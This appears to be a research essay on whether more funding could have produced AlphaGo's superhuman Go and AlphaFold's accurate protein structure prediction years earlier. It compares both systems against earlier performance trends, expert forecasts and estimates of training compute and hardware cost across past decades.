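# Could earlier investment have produced superhuman Go or accurate protein structure prediction years sooner?

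## The two breakthroughs and the question of whether they came late

AlphaGo and AlphaFold are artificial intelligence systems from DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and in 2020 most of its predictions came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. Other researchers had worked on both problems for decades, usually in small groups with small budgets. DeepMind succeeded within a few years of starting, which raises the question of whether somebody else could have succeeded much sooner with similar funding.

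At the time, people thought the results had come early. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), wrote that the win over Lee came "a decade earlier than many predicted". DeepMind (2020) quoted Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, as saying the protein result came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". But forecasters mostly extrapolate from a field's progress at its current level of funding, so a result can arrive a decade before they predicted and still be years later than it could have been.

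### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves, far too many for any computer to check.

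Chess programs deal with the same problem, on a smaller scale, by looking a limited number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting position with a formula. Nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go. From 2006, programmers avoided the need for one by using Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing many continuations to the end, partly at random, and concentrates on the moves that have won most often. These programs reached strong amateur level.

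AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability of being good. The value network takes a position and estimates who is winning. DeepMind first trained the policy network on about 29 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. The network then learned through self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself and training shifted it towards moves that led to wins.

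The value network needed data that no human archive could supply. When DeepMind trained it on human games, the network memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same outcome. DeepMind largely solved this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a separate self-play game.

During a match, AlphaGo's search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tries moves that the policy network rates highly early on, and a move's bonus shrinks each time it is tried. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one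 quick play-out to the end of the game. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

Go players measure strength in several ways that convert roughly into one another. Elo is a numerical rating in which a player who is d points ahead should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games, so a 230-point lead means winning about 79%. Silver and colleagues equate that lead with one amateur dan, or rank (professionals have separate ranks, up to 9 dan). One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, a free stone that the weaker player places before the game starts. AlphaGo's Elo rating was 2,890 on a single machine. With both networks switched off, it fell to 1,457, below the best existing programs.

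Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, between 5 and 9 October 2015. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, though Fan Hui won two of five faster informal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. A stronger version then played Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won 4–1. Lee said afterwards that it was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). The program had clearly beaten one of the best players, but calling it "superhuman" in March 2016 is therefore a slight overstatement.

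### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of residues is now cheap, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Experimenters deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB), which held about 175,000 entries by 2021 (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*).

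AlphaFold also relies on a much larger body of data, the sequences of proteins whose shape nobody has measured. Related proteins from different organisms usually fold similarly, and a multiple sequence alignment lines up their sequences so that corresponding positions can be compared. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so the two positions tend to change together across the alignment. This coevolution signal is evidence of which parts of the chain lie close together in the folded protein, even when they are far apart along the chain.

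*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the first AlphaFold, which worked in two steps. A neural network used the alignment to predict the distance between every pair of residues, and a separate procedure then bent a model of the chain until it fitted those distances.

DeepMind started from scratch for the 2020 version. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that turns an alignment into atomic coordinates. It keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for pairs of residues, and passes information between them through 48 successive blocks. Part of each block works on triangles of residues, because the three distances in a triangle must be consistent with one another to describe a real object. A final module treats each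 residue as a small, free-floating rigid body and moves them all into place. The whole network then runs several more times on its own output. Training corrects every part of the network according to errors in the finished structure, so the intermediate steps don't have to be accurate in themselves.

The test for such systems is CASP, a competition held every two years, which the biologist John Moult and others founded in 1994. Organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found, or will soon find, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequences, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which. To calculate the main score, GDT_TS, assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one, work out the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a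 ten-millionth of a millimetre), and average the four figures. If 40% are within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 70. Random models score around 20, and 50 means the overall shape is roughly right.

In 2018 AlphaFold produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 hardest protein segments, against 14 for the next best team. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 round, call that result "more incremental than transformational" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

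Researchers judge predicted protein structures against experimental ones rather than against a human expert like Lee Sedol, because nobody can work out a protein's shape from its sequence unaided. A GDT_TS of about 90 is the usual mark for accuracy comparable to experiment, although Lupas and colleagues and Bouatta and colleagues both set the strict threshold at 95. Experimental structures also contain errors, which limits how closely predictions can match them. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues found no rise over the last three rounds of CASP in the share of single-protein predictions within 1 Å of experiment, which is consistent with the field having reached that limit.

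AlphaFold predicts the final shape of a protein chain but does not explain how the chain folds into it. The folding process, which usually takes milliseconds to seconds, is a separate scientific problem, although press coverage often said that DeepMind had solved "protein folding". Bouatta and colleagues compare the system to a powerful new experimental technique. The question of timing therefore concerns structure prediction, which is useful enough without an explanation of folding.

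### Training compute and running cost

Both systems needed computing power to train and to run. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Inference compute is the computing the finished system needs to choose a move or predict a structure.

AlphaGo's three main training stages took about three weeks, one day and one week on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), equivalent to roughly four years on one GPU. For the match with Fan Hui, it ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs. A single machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs played only about 250 Elo points worse, so most of that hardware added roughly one rank. AlphaFold took about 11 days to train on 128 cores of Google's neural-network chips, and DeepMind trained several models this way. Predicting the structure of a protein with 384 residues takes about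 a minute on one GPU, plus the time to search the sequence databases.

For an earlier Go project, slow training would have been less of an obstacle than slow play. A team with only five of AlphaGo's GPUs could in principle have completed the same training in most of a year, but it could not have taken a day over each move against Lee Sedol. Running speed matters much less for AlphaFold, because a protein biologist would happily wait a week for a structure that might take a year to determine in the laboratory. Slow training would still have delayed progress, since researchers learn from failed attempts, and each one takes months on slow machines.

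### What "late" would mean

A result of this kind requires at least three things: enough computing at an affordable price, the right ideas, and enough data. It can arrive only after all of them are in place and someone has had time to build the system. If everything was in place by 2008, say, and nothing happened until 2016 because nobody paid for the work, then the lack of funding delayed progress by eight years. If one requirement was still missing in 2015, the earlier shortage of money did little harm unless money could have supplied what was missing.

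A related term, hardware overhang, describes a situation in which existing computers could do a task but nobody has written the program. The program may be missing because nobody would fund it or because nobody yet knew how to write it, so an overhang does not by itself prove that progress was deferred.

Money also speeds up progress on some requirements more than others. Computing is the easiest to buy early. If its price halves every two years, a team with eight times the budget can afford a given training run six years sooner. In Go, computing can also produce data through self-play. Laboratories determine protein structures one at a time, so more funding adds to them only slowly. The effect of money on ideas is the hardest to judge, because a larger team tries more things but may still miss the right one. The requirements also overlap, since a better idea can reduce the computing a system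 needs.

Answering the question requires a definite result, a starting date and a budget. For Go, the result is a program that wins an even match against a top professional at normal speed, and for proteins it is a median GDT_TS of about 90 on CASP targets. The starting dates considered here for steady funding are 1990, 2000, 2006 and 2010. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* puts the AlphaGo team at 20 people, and the researcher Eric Jang speaks of "millions of dollars of research and compute" in his interview with Dwarkesh, *Eric Jang*. A comparable team funded for a decade would cost tens of millions of dollars. Whether a government could have achieved these results sooner by spending billions is a different question, and a less interesting one for anybody deciding where to put an ordinary research grant.

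The date when extra investment began limits how much sooner either result could have come. Hassabis proposed the protein project about four years before it succeeded, according to Fortune (2020). If a project takes four years, money arriving in 2010 could have advanced the Go result by about two years and the protein result by about six. Money arriving in 1990 could have advanced both by more than twenty years, but only if the computing, ideas and data could all have been ready by the mid-1990s.

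DeepMind's speed is weaker evidence of deferred progress than it looks. A company that chooses its problems well will enter a field just as the last requirement is met, and will then succeed quickly whether or not the field had been underfunded. DeepMind also brought experts in neural networks and access to Google's computers, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of money. But Scientific American found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in AlphaGo's algorithms and described its hardware as fairly standard, which is what one would expect if the result could have been achieved earlier. Silver and colleagues do call their search algorithm new and their combination of training methods novel. The trouble with the value network suggests why both descriptions can be fair. Even if the methods may all be old, someone still has to find out why the obvious way of using them fails.

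### What different kinds of evidence can show

All the evidence is indirect, because nobody can rerun the 1990s with a bigger research budget. Ratings of Go programs and scores from successive CASPs can show whether DeepMind's results were well above the existing trend or close to it, though a jump above the trend could come from a new idea as easily as from more money. Historical computing prices can show when a given training run became affordable. Running modern game programs on old computers shows how well those machines could have played with better software, but not whether anyone at the time could have written or trained it.

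Later replications help estimate the investment needed to repeat a result. In 2021 *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* presented RoseTTAFold, a system whose accuracy approached AlphaFold's. Its developers already knew that the task was possible and had seen the outline of DeepMind's method. A team in 2005 would have had neither advantage, so the investment needed for a replication is probably a lower bound on what the first success would have required. Training a modern system on less data can help estimate when the archives became large enough. Old publications show when each idea first appeared in print, which may be long before anyone could make it work.

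Theories of innovation can suggest whether a lack of computing power or a lack of funding usually delays new ideas, but they can't settle what happened with Go or protein structure prediction. Spending records can test whether these fields were short of money. Lupas and colleagues credit "many billions of dollars in public investment" with producing the data that AlphaFold learned from, so any shortage in the protein case was in funding for prediction, not for protein science as a whole.

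## How far ahead of earlier trends the two systems were

### One stone a year

Go programs play against people and earn the same ranks, so their progress is easier to track than that of most software. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, combined several partial records and concluded that the best programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

Data for the 1990s come from the Ing Challenge, where each year the winner of a computer tournament played teenage trainees ranked around 6 dan, with a handicap that shrank as programs won. Programs improved by slightly less than one stone a year, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three-year period. For 2009 to 2013, Grace used KGS, an internet server that rates people and programs together, where a version of the leading program Zen gained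 close to one rank a year. Figures for the 1980s are nearly guesses because programs rarely entered human tournaments.

A second record shows slightly slower progress. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots well-publicised games between people and leading programs, starting in 1989. At the end of 1997 Handtalk, the strongest program of the time, took 11 handicap stones against three Taiwanese trainees and beat two of them. That implies a strength of about 6 kyu (kyu ranks are below dan and count down to 1 as a player improves). Zen reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011, ten ranks higher after about 14 years, or 0.7 ranks a year. The two ranks come from different rating systems, so the difference between 0.7 ranks a year and 1 may not be meaningful.

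The same site treats a 9-dan professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur, four stones above Zen. A program gaining one stone a year from the start of 2012 would have closed that gap at the start of 2016, and one gaining 0.7 stones a year would have closed it in late 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so on this scale it was roughly in line with the earlier trend.

But progress had slowed after 2011, as Brundage (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. Handicap games against 9-dan professionals show the same slowdown. Zen beat Masaki Takemiya with four stones in 2012, Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with four in 2013, and Zen beat Koichi Kobayashi with three in March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee. This is an improvement of one stone in four years. It probably understates the programs' strength, since they might have won with fewer stones, but extending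 that trend would have predicted an even match some time in the late 2020s. The predicted date depends heavily on which part of the record one extends.

### From stones to Elo

In a 2021 discussion, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over how smoothly AI progresses. Yudkowsky, who expects sudden jumps, thought AlphaGo was one. Christiano, who expects mostly steady progress, tried to estimate the size of the jump, and his final estimate was much higher than his first.

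Christiano's comparison starts with programs at 4 to 5 amateur dan in 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four to five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from running it on more hardware. This is almost exactly the earlier rate of improvement. In Christiano's view, the best humans were only another one or two stones stronger, because ranks at the top are close together. Beating them was therefore only slightly ahead of the earlier trend.

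But AlphaGo was still improving quickly when it played Lee, so Christiano then looked at its 2017 successors. The best of them was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo by DeepMind's ratings. (Christiano calls it AlphaZero, but the figures come from DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that learned only from self-play.) He estimated that it was 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, attributed about three of those stones to computing, and concluded that it was roughly six years ahead of schedule.

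Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones. He argued that a graph of chess progress would look odd if it measured strength in pawn handicaps, and that professional Go ranks might be close together in stones but far apart in the chance of winning. He also worried that somebody looking back could always find a measure that made events look predictable. And he doubted that programs had been 5 dan in 2012, suspecting that the rank held only under narrow conditions such as fast games. This last doubt has some basis, since Zen earned its 5-dan rank in games at 15 seconds a move, which suits a computer better than a person.

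Christiano replied that by a "stone" he meant the Elo difference worth one stone among amateurs, and that the graph showing progress of one stone a year dated from before AlphaGo. He then recalculated the lead in Elo. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate of about 200 points a year. It took five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and some more because ratings from self-play exaggerate differences near the top. That left 7 to 9 years, which he then revised to a best guess of 10.

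The table below applies the same arithmetic to each version of AlphaGo that DeepMind rated. It assumes a 2012 program rated at about 1,985 points, based on Christiano's 3,200-point gap, and subtracts nothing for hardware.

| Version | Date | Elo | Years of progress since 2012, at 200 points a year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine | October 2015 | 2,890 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
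| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,140 | 5.8 | 3 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 8.8 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4,858 | 14.4 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 16 | 11 |

The relevant figure for the first win over a top professional is five years, or perhaps three with Christiano's deduction for hardware. The ten-year figure mostly measures how far DeepMind went past human players in the following 19 months.

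A stricter definition of success would give a later date. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo Master beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero then won 89 of 100 games against Master. AlphaGo Zero was therefore better than any human, unless Ke Jie could have won nearly nine in ten games against Master.

### How much of the lead was hardware

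In his post, written a few days before the match with Lee, Brundage argued that AlphaGo should impress people somewhat less once they adjusted for hardware, data and effort. The hardware adjustment relies on a test DeepMind published, in which different configurations of AlphaGo had two seconds per move.

| Processors | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
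| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

Crazy Stone used slightly fewer than 48 processors and no GPUs, and Brundage found no earlier program that ran on more than about 36 processors. In DeepMind's comparison with other programs, AlphaGo ran on the machine with eight GPUs. With a single GPU, it would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than its rivals on equal hardware, but by an unknown amount.

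I don't think the table supports much more than that, and parts of it point the other way.

Adding a second GPU, which a hobbyist could have afforded in 2015, raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, enough to win about 96% of games against the one-GPU version. The single GPU was probably too slow to keep up with 48 processors, so the one-GPU version is a poor guide to how well the program could play on modest equipment. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added only 278 points, or about 54 per doubling. At that rate, nobody could have bought enough computers to close the 900-point gap between the 2012 programs and single-machine AlphaGo.

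Older programs gained more from faster machines. In a 2013 study, Grace cites experiments in which doubling the computing power added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, and judges that hardware could account for about half of the progress in Go. That half would be half a stone a year, or 115 Elo points, which would take slightly more than one doubling a year. Processors were doubling in power only about every two years, so either programmers were also moving to larger machines or hardware accounted for less than half of the progress.

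Sarah Constantin (2017) went further than Brundage. She argued that exponential growth in hardware had produced roughly linear growth in Elo, so deep learning (neural networks with many layers) had not clearly beaten the existing trend in Go. But her hardware curve comes from AlphaGo itself, so it shows how AlphaGo improves with more hardware, not how the older programs would have.

Brundage's adjustment for data looks less justified now. He suspected that AlphaGo owed some of its strength to its large collection of human games, and said that training without them would be more impressive. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games and was much stronger than AlphaGo.

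Brundage's adjustment for effort has held up better. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, including specialists in computer Go, while individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the earlier programs. He argued that progress from such a team should surprise nobody, and that a forecast based on small teams' results was bound to miss it. He thought that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the unadjusted trend, and that nobody had done the work needed to say whether it was ahead of an adjusted one.

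### What people had predicted

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected a computer to need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional. One of those experts was Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and knew the field well.

Other forecasts were much closer. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was one year too early. Progress later slowed, so he would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2014. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

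Brundage also relays a remark by the game programmer Alex Champandard about a meeting of game-AI experts a year or so before the announcement. The experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or somebody similar could speed up progress in Go. This is the most useful of the forecasts for deciding whether money was the constraint, because it concerns the effect of a change in spending. But it is second-hand, and Brundage published it after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so hindsight may have made the reported version more accurate than the original forecast.

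Nobody had surveyed the experts properly, so the ten-year figure reflects the views of the people journalists happened to ask. Coulom and Champandard may not have disagreed, since the experts at Champandard's meeting were considering what a large new effort would achieve.

### Scores at CASP

Protein structure prediction has no steady trend comparable to Go's one stone a year. The best measure of progress is the score on CASP's hardest targets, called "free-modelling" targets, for which the Protein Data Bank contains no similar structure to copy from. DeepMind's 2020 announcement charts the best team's median GDT_TS on these targets in each round. From 2006 to 2016, the median moved between roughly 30 and a little over 40, with no steady rise. It was just under 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold won, and 87 in 2020.

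Each round uses new proteins, and some sets are harder than others, so a flat line does not prove that methods stood still for ten years. But a flat line never reaches 90 however far it is extended, so it cannot give a number of years ahead of trend like the one Christiano calculated for Go.

A trend that starts later, in 2016, is a poor guide to what the field would have done without DeepMind, because the best score in 2018 was DeepMind's own. The best score rose by nearly 20 points between 2016 and 2018, and two more rounds at that pace would have brought it above 90 in 2022, which makes the 2020 result about one round early.

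The other entrants' results give a better idea of how far ahead AlphaFold was. In 2018 it had a clear lead over the next best team, but a good rival might have closed the gap by the next round. In 2020 the next best method's typical backbone error was nearly three times AlphaFold's. Competitors were further behind than before, even though they had had two years to study the first AlphaFold. If DeepMind had stopped after 2018, prediction would probably have kept improving, but nothing in the 2020 results suggests that anyone else was about to reach experimental accuracy.

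### How soon rivals caught up

In Go, rivals were closer. Programmers had begun trying deep neural networks late in 2014, and their programs had improved by the time DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui. Facebook's darkforest, the work of one or two people, had gained two or three ranks in a few months and held a solid 5 dan on KGS. Its developers said it lost a tournament game to a version of Zen only because of a glitch. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because it had added neural networks.

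AlphaGo did not influence these gains, so they are the best available evidence of what would have happened without DeepMind. On the scale used above, a 7 dan program was about two stones weaker than the top professionals, and a 6 dan program about three. At a gain of one stone a year, somebody else's program would have won an even match against a top professional in 2018 or 2019. That agrees with the Elo calculation's estimate of three years, although both estimates are rough and the new programs were improving faster than one stone a year.

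Actual progress was quicker. The Japanese company Dwango backed DeepZenGo, a neural-network version of Zen, which won one of three games against the 9-dan professional Cho Chikun in November 2016 and beat Iyama Yuta in March 2017. The Chinese company Tencent reportedly started work on its program, Fine Art, in early 2016. It reached professional strength by the end of that year and later beat Ke Jie several times online. So the followers were about a year behind, but they had DeepMind's published method and knew it worked.

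RoseTTAFold's developers published in July 2021, less than eight months after the CASP results. They had DeepMind's result to aim at, so that gap is a minimum for DeepMind's lead. The much wider gap in accuracy at CASP in 2020 suggests that the true lead was several times longer.

### Why a trend cannot separate money from technology

DeepMind was five years ahead of the trend in Go, but small teams with little money had set that trend, so the lead doesn't show how much sooner a well-funded team could have started. The graph of playing strength would show the same gain of one stone a year, followed by a jump, in either of two cases. In the first, a top-level program became possible only in 2014, when neural networks and GPUs were good enough, and DeepMind built one straight away. In the second, it had been possible since 2006, but nobody funded it until DeepMind did.

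The reasons for progress listed by computer-go.info include better programs, faster processors, neural networks, rented computing and corporate sponsorship. The last three all became important to Go within a few years of each other. The causes also changed during the steady part of the trend. From about 2000 to 2006, according to the site, Go programs could make little use of faster processors. Monte Carlo tree search then made extra computing useful again. A large hardware budget in 2003 would have helped a team little unless it also found the new search method.

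Chess, by comparison, had a well-funded project much earlier. IBM's engineers spent more than a decade on Deep Blue, and Scientific American describes its challenge to Garry Kasparov as widely expected, in contrast to AlphaGo's sudden rise. Christiano concludes more generally that large jumps are more likely in neglected fields. But besides funding, chess had a method that could turn faster hardware into better play throughout that period.

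Zen and darkforest, both built by small teams, improved sharply within months of adopting neural networks. If money alone had produced the jump in Go, programs without much funding should have stayed on the old trend, so their improvement suggests that a good part of the jump came from a technique that had only recently become practical. But Facebook could supply darkforest with 64 GPUs, and not every programmer had access to that much hardware. When DeepMind announced its result, Persson (2016), who was writing his own Go program, replied that he had neither the time nor the resources to train neural networks.

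## What the training would have cost on earlier hardware

After DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in January 2016, a member of a Go forum calculated in the thread *Paper discussion* that the first training stage alone needed 150 GPU-weeks. Computing became roughly 100,000 times cheaper between 1995 and 2015, so whether a research project with $10 million could have afforded all of AlphaGo's training depends on the year.

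### How much computing each system used

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) uses one of two methods to estimate training compute by multiplying the number of GPUs by the training time and the chip's rated speed, then taking about a third of the result, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. AlphaGo's three training stages took 1,450 GPU-days. If DeepMind used Nvidia's K40, rated at 4.2 trillion operations a second, the total is 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The K80 is twice as fast, so using it would double the total.

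The second method is to count the arithmetic operations. Most layers of AlphaGo's policy network apply 192 filters to each of the 361 points on the board, and each filter combines 3 × 3 × 192 numbers. One such layer therefore takes about 120 million multiplications and as many additions, and the whole network takes about 2.8 billion operations per position. Training takes about three times as many operations per position, because the computer must also trace errors backwards through the network. DeepMind trained the network on 16 positions at a time for 340 million steps, which comes to 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

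| Stage | GPU-days | FLOP from GPU time (K40) | FLOP from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, human games | 1,050 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^19 |
| Policy network, self-play | 50 | 6 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^18 |
| Value network, including its self-play games | 350 | 4.2 × 10^19 | 2.6 × 10^19 |
| Total | 1,450 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^19 |

The counts for the two self-play rows assume games of 150 moves. The totals differ by a factor of more than two, which is normal for such estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI systems, gives a higher figure of 3.8 × 10^20 for the version that played Fan Hui, and 1.9 × 10^21, five times as much, for the version that beat Lee Sedol. The second figure is more relevant here because the result in question is a win over a top professional, but it is less certain because DeepMind published much less about how it trained that version.

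Epoch AI puts the training compute for the 2020 AlphaFold at 3.0 × 10^21 operations. Over 11 days on 128 cores, that is 25 trillion operations a second per core, a bit under half the chip's rated speed. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, gives 30–50% of rated speed as the usual range for large training runs, so the figure is plausible. The 2018 AlphaFold used only about 10^20 operations.

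Published estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of about 250. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, puts it at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* also puts it above 10^23. But Epoch AI's database lists 6.5 × 10^20, which almost certainly leaves out the self-play games. According to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and simulated 1,600 continuations for each move. At 150 moves a game, the network would have run about 1.2 trillion times. Even with a network as small as the original AlphaGo's, the games alone would take 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

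However, beating Lee required less compute than the larger figure. Carey notes that AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that beat Lee about halfway through those 4.9 million games. Playing half the games with the original network would take 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, but AlphaGo Zero's network was several times larger, so reaching that level from self-play alone probably took around 10^22 FLOP.

KataGo, a later open-source program, also learned from self-play. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang says KataGo cut the computing needed for a very strong program 40-fold. Dividing AlphaGo Zero's total by 40 gives 4 × 10^21, a very rough estimate that may be too high.

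### The price of computing

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates costs by assuming that chips last two years and run at 35% of their rated speed. By its fitted trend, a large training run in October 2015 used up $30,000 worth of chips. The corresponding compute trend in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) starts at 4 × 10^21 FLOP. Together these imply that a dollar bought about 6 billion operations a second of rated speed in 2015.

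This price may be slightly too low. At this price, AlphaGo Zero's training would have used about $1.2 million of chips. Carey estimates about $3 million, assuming that Google's own costs were a tenth of its rental prices.

For earlier years, Carey quotes two trends from AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every four years over the previous quarter-century, but more recently it had been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Epoch AI's trend for GPUs falls between the two: speed per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or rises tenfold in a little over eight years.

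The table extends two of these trends backwards from the 2015 price.

| Year | Operations per second per dollar, long-run trend | Operations per second per dollar, GPU trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 60,000 | – |
| 2000 | 1.1 million | – |
| 2005 | 19 million | – |
| 2007 | 60 million | 650 million |
| 2010 | 340 million | 1.5 billion |
| 2015 | 6 billion | 6 billion |

These figures are extrapolated from a single price and are not the prices of actual machines. Those for the 1990s could easily be several times too high or too low.

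The GPU column starts in 2007 because around then programmers could first run general calculations on graphics chips without rewriting them as graphics operations. If ordinary processors were still on the long-run trend, GPUs made arithmetic about ten times cheaper almost at once, a drop that would normally have taken four years. The size of this drop is only a rough estimate because it assumes that both trends meet in 2015.

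Researchers were slow to take advantage of the lower price. According to OpenAI, GPUs were uncommon in machine learning before 2012, and most large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight of them because few groups had the software to train on more. A well-funded group could have hired people to write that software in 2008, but it would first have needed a reason to think larger networks were worth training.

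### How long a $10 million machine would have taken

The training time is

time = FLOP ÷ (budget ÷ price × utilisation),

where "price" is the cost of one operation per second of rated speed, and "utilisation" is the share of that speed the machine achieves in practice.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that processors accounted for 44% of hardware and energy costs, the rest of the server for 29%, and the network connecting the machines for 17%. The remainder was energy, so a $10 million machine contains about $5 million of processors. In 2005, those processors would have been rated at 95 trillion operations a second and achieved about 33 trillion. The training for the match with Lee needed 1.9 × 10^21 operations, which would have taken 1.8 years at that speed.

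| System | FLOP | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2010, GPU trend | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 3.8 × 10^20 | 115 years | 6 years | 4 months | 7 days | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 1.9 × 10^21 | 570 years | 32 years | 1.8 years | 5 weeks | 8 days | 2 days |
| AlphaFold (2020) | 3.0 × 10^21 | 900 years | 51 years | 3 years | 2 months | 13 days | 3 days |
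| KataGo | 4 × 10^21 | 1,200 years | 68 years | 4 years | 11 weeks | 18 days | 4 days |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 × 10^23 | 48,000 years | 2,700 years | 150 years | 9 years | 2 years | 6 months |

If the machine lasts two years, these times imply that AlphaGo's training for the match with Lee would have used up about $2.9 billion of equipment in 1995, $160 million in 2000, $9 million in 2005, $500,000 in 2010 and less than $30,000 in 2015. These figures cover only the days the project used the machine. Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware for a large training run cost 10 to 100 times the value of the hardware the run used up, so the price of a whole machine is a better guide to what a project would have needed.

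In the early years, a project would have finished sooner by waiting for better hardware than by starting training immediately. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys grows tenfold every four years, a run that would take T years on a machine bought today finishes after w + T × 10^(−w/4) years when the team waits w years to buy. This total is shortest when the run itself takes 4 ÷ ln 10, or about 1.7 years, so a team facing a longer run would finish sooner by waiting. For the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, the best plan was to buy the machine at the start of 2005 and finish in late 2006. Funding in 1990 could have paid for fifteen years of research on methods, but it wouldn't have made the final training run finish any earlier.

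A government could have spent more. On the long-run trend, a $100 million machine, which is closer to the price of a national supercomputer, would move every date four years earlier. In 2000, that machine would still have needed about three years to train the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and about five to train AlphaFold.

### How much computing researchers actually used

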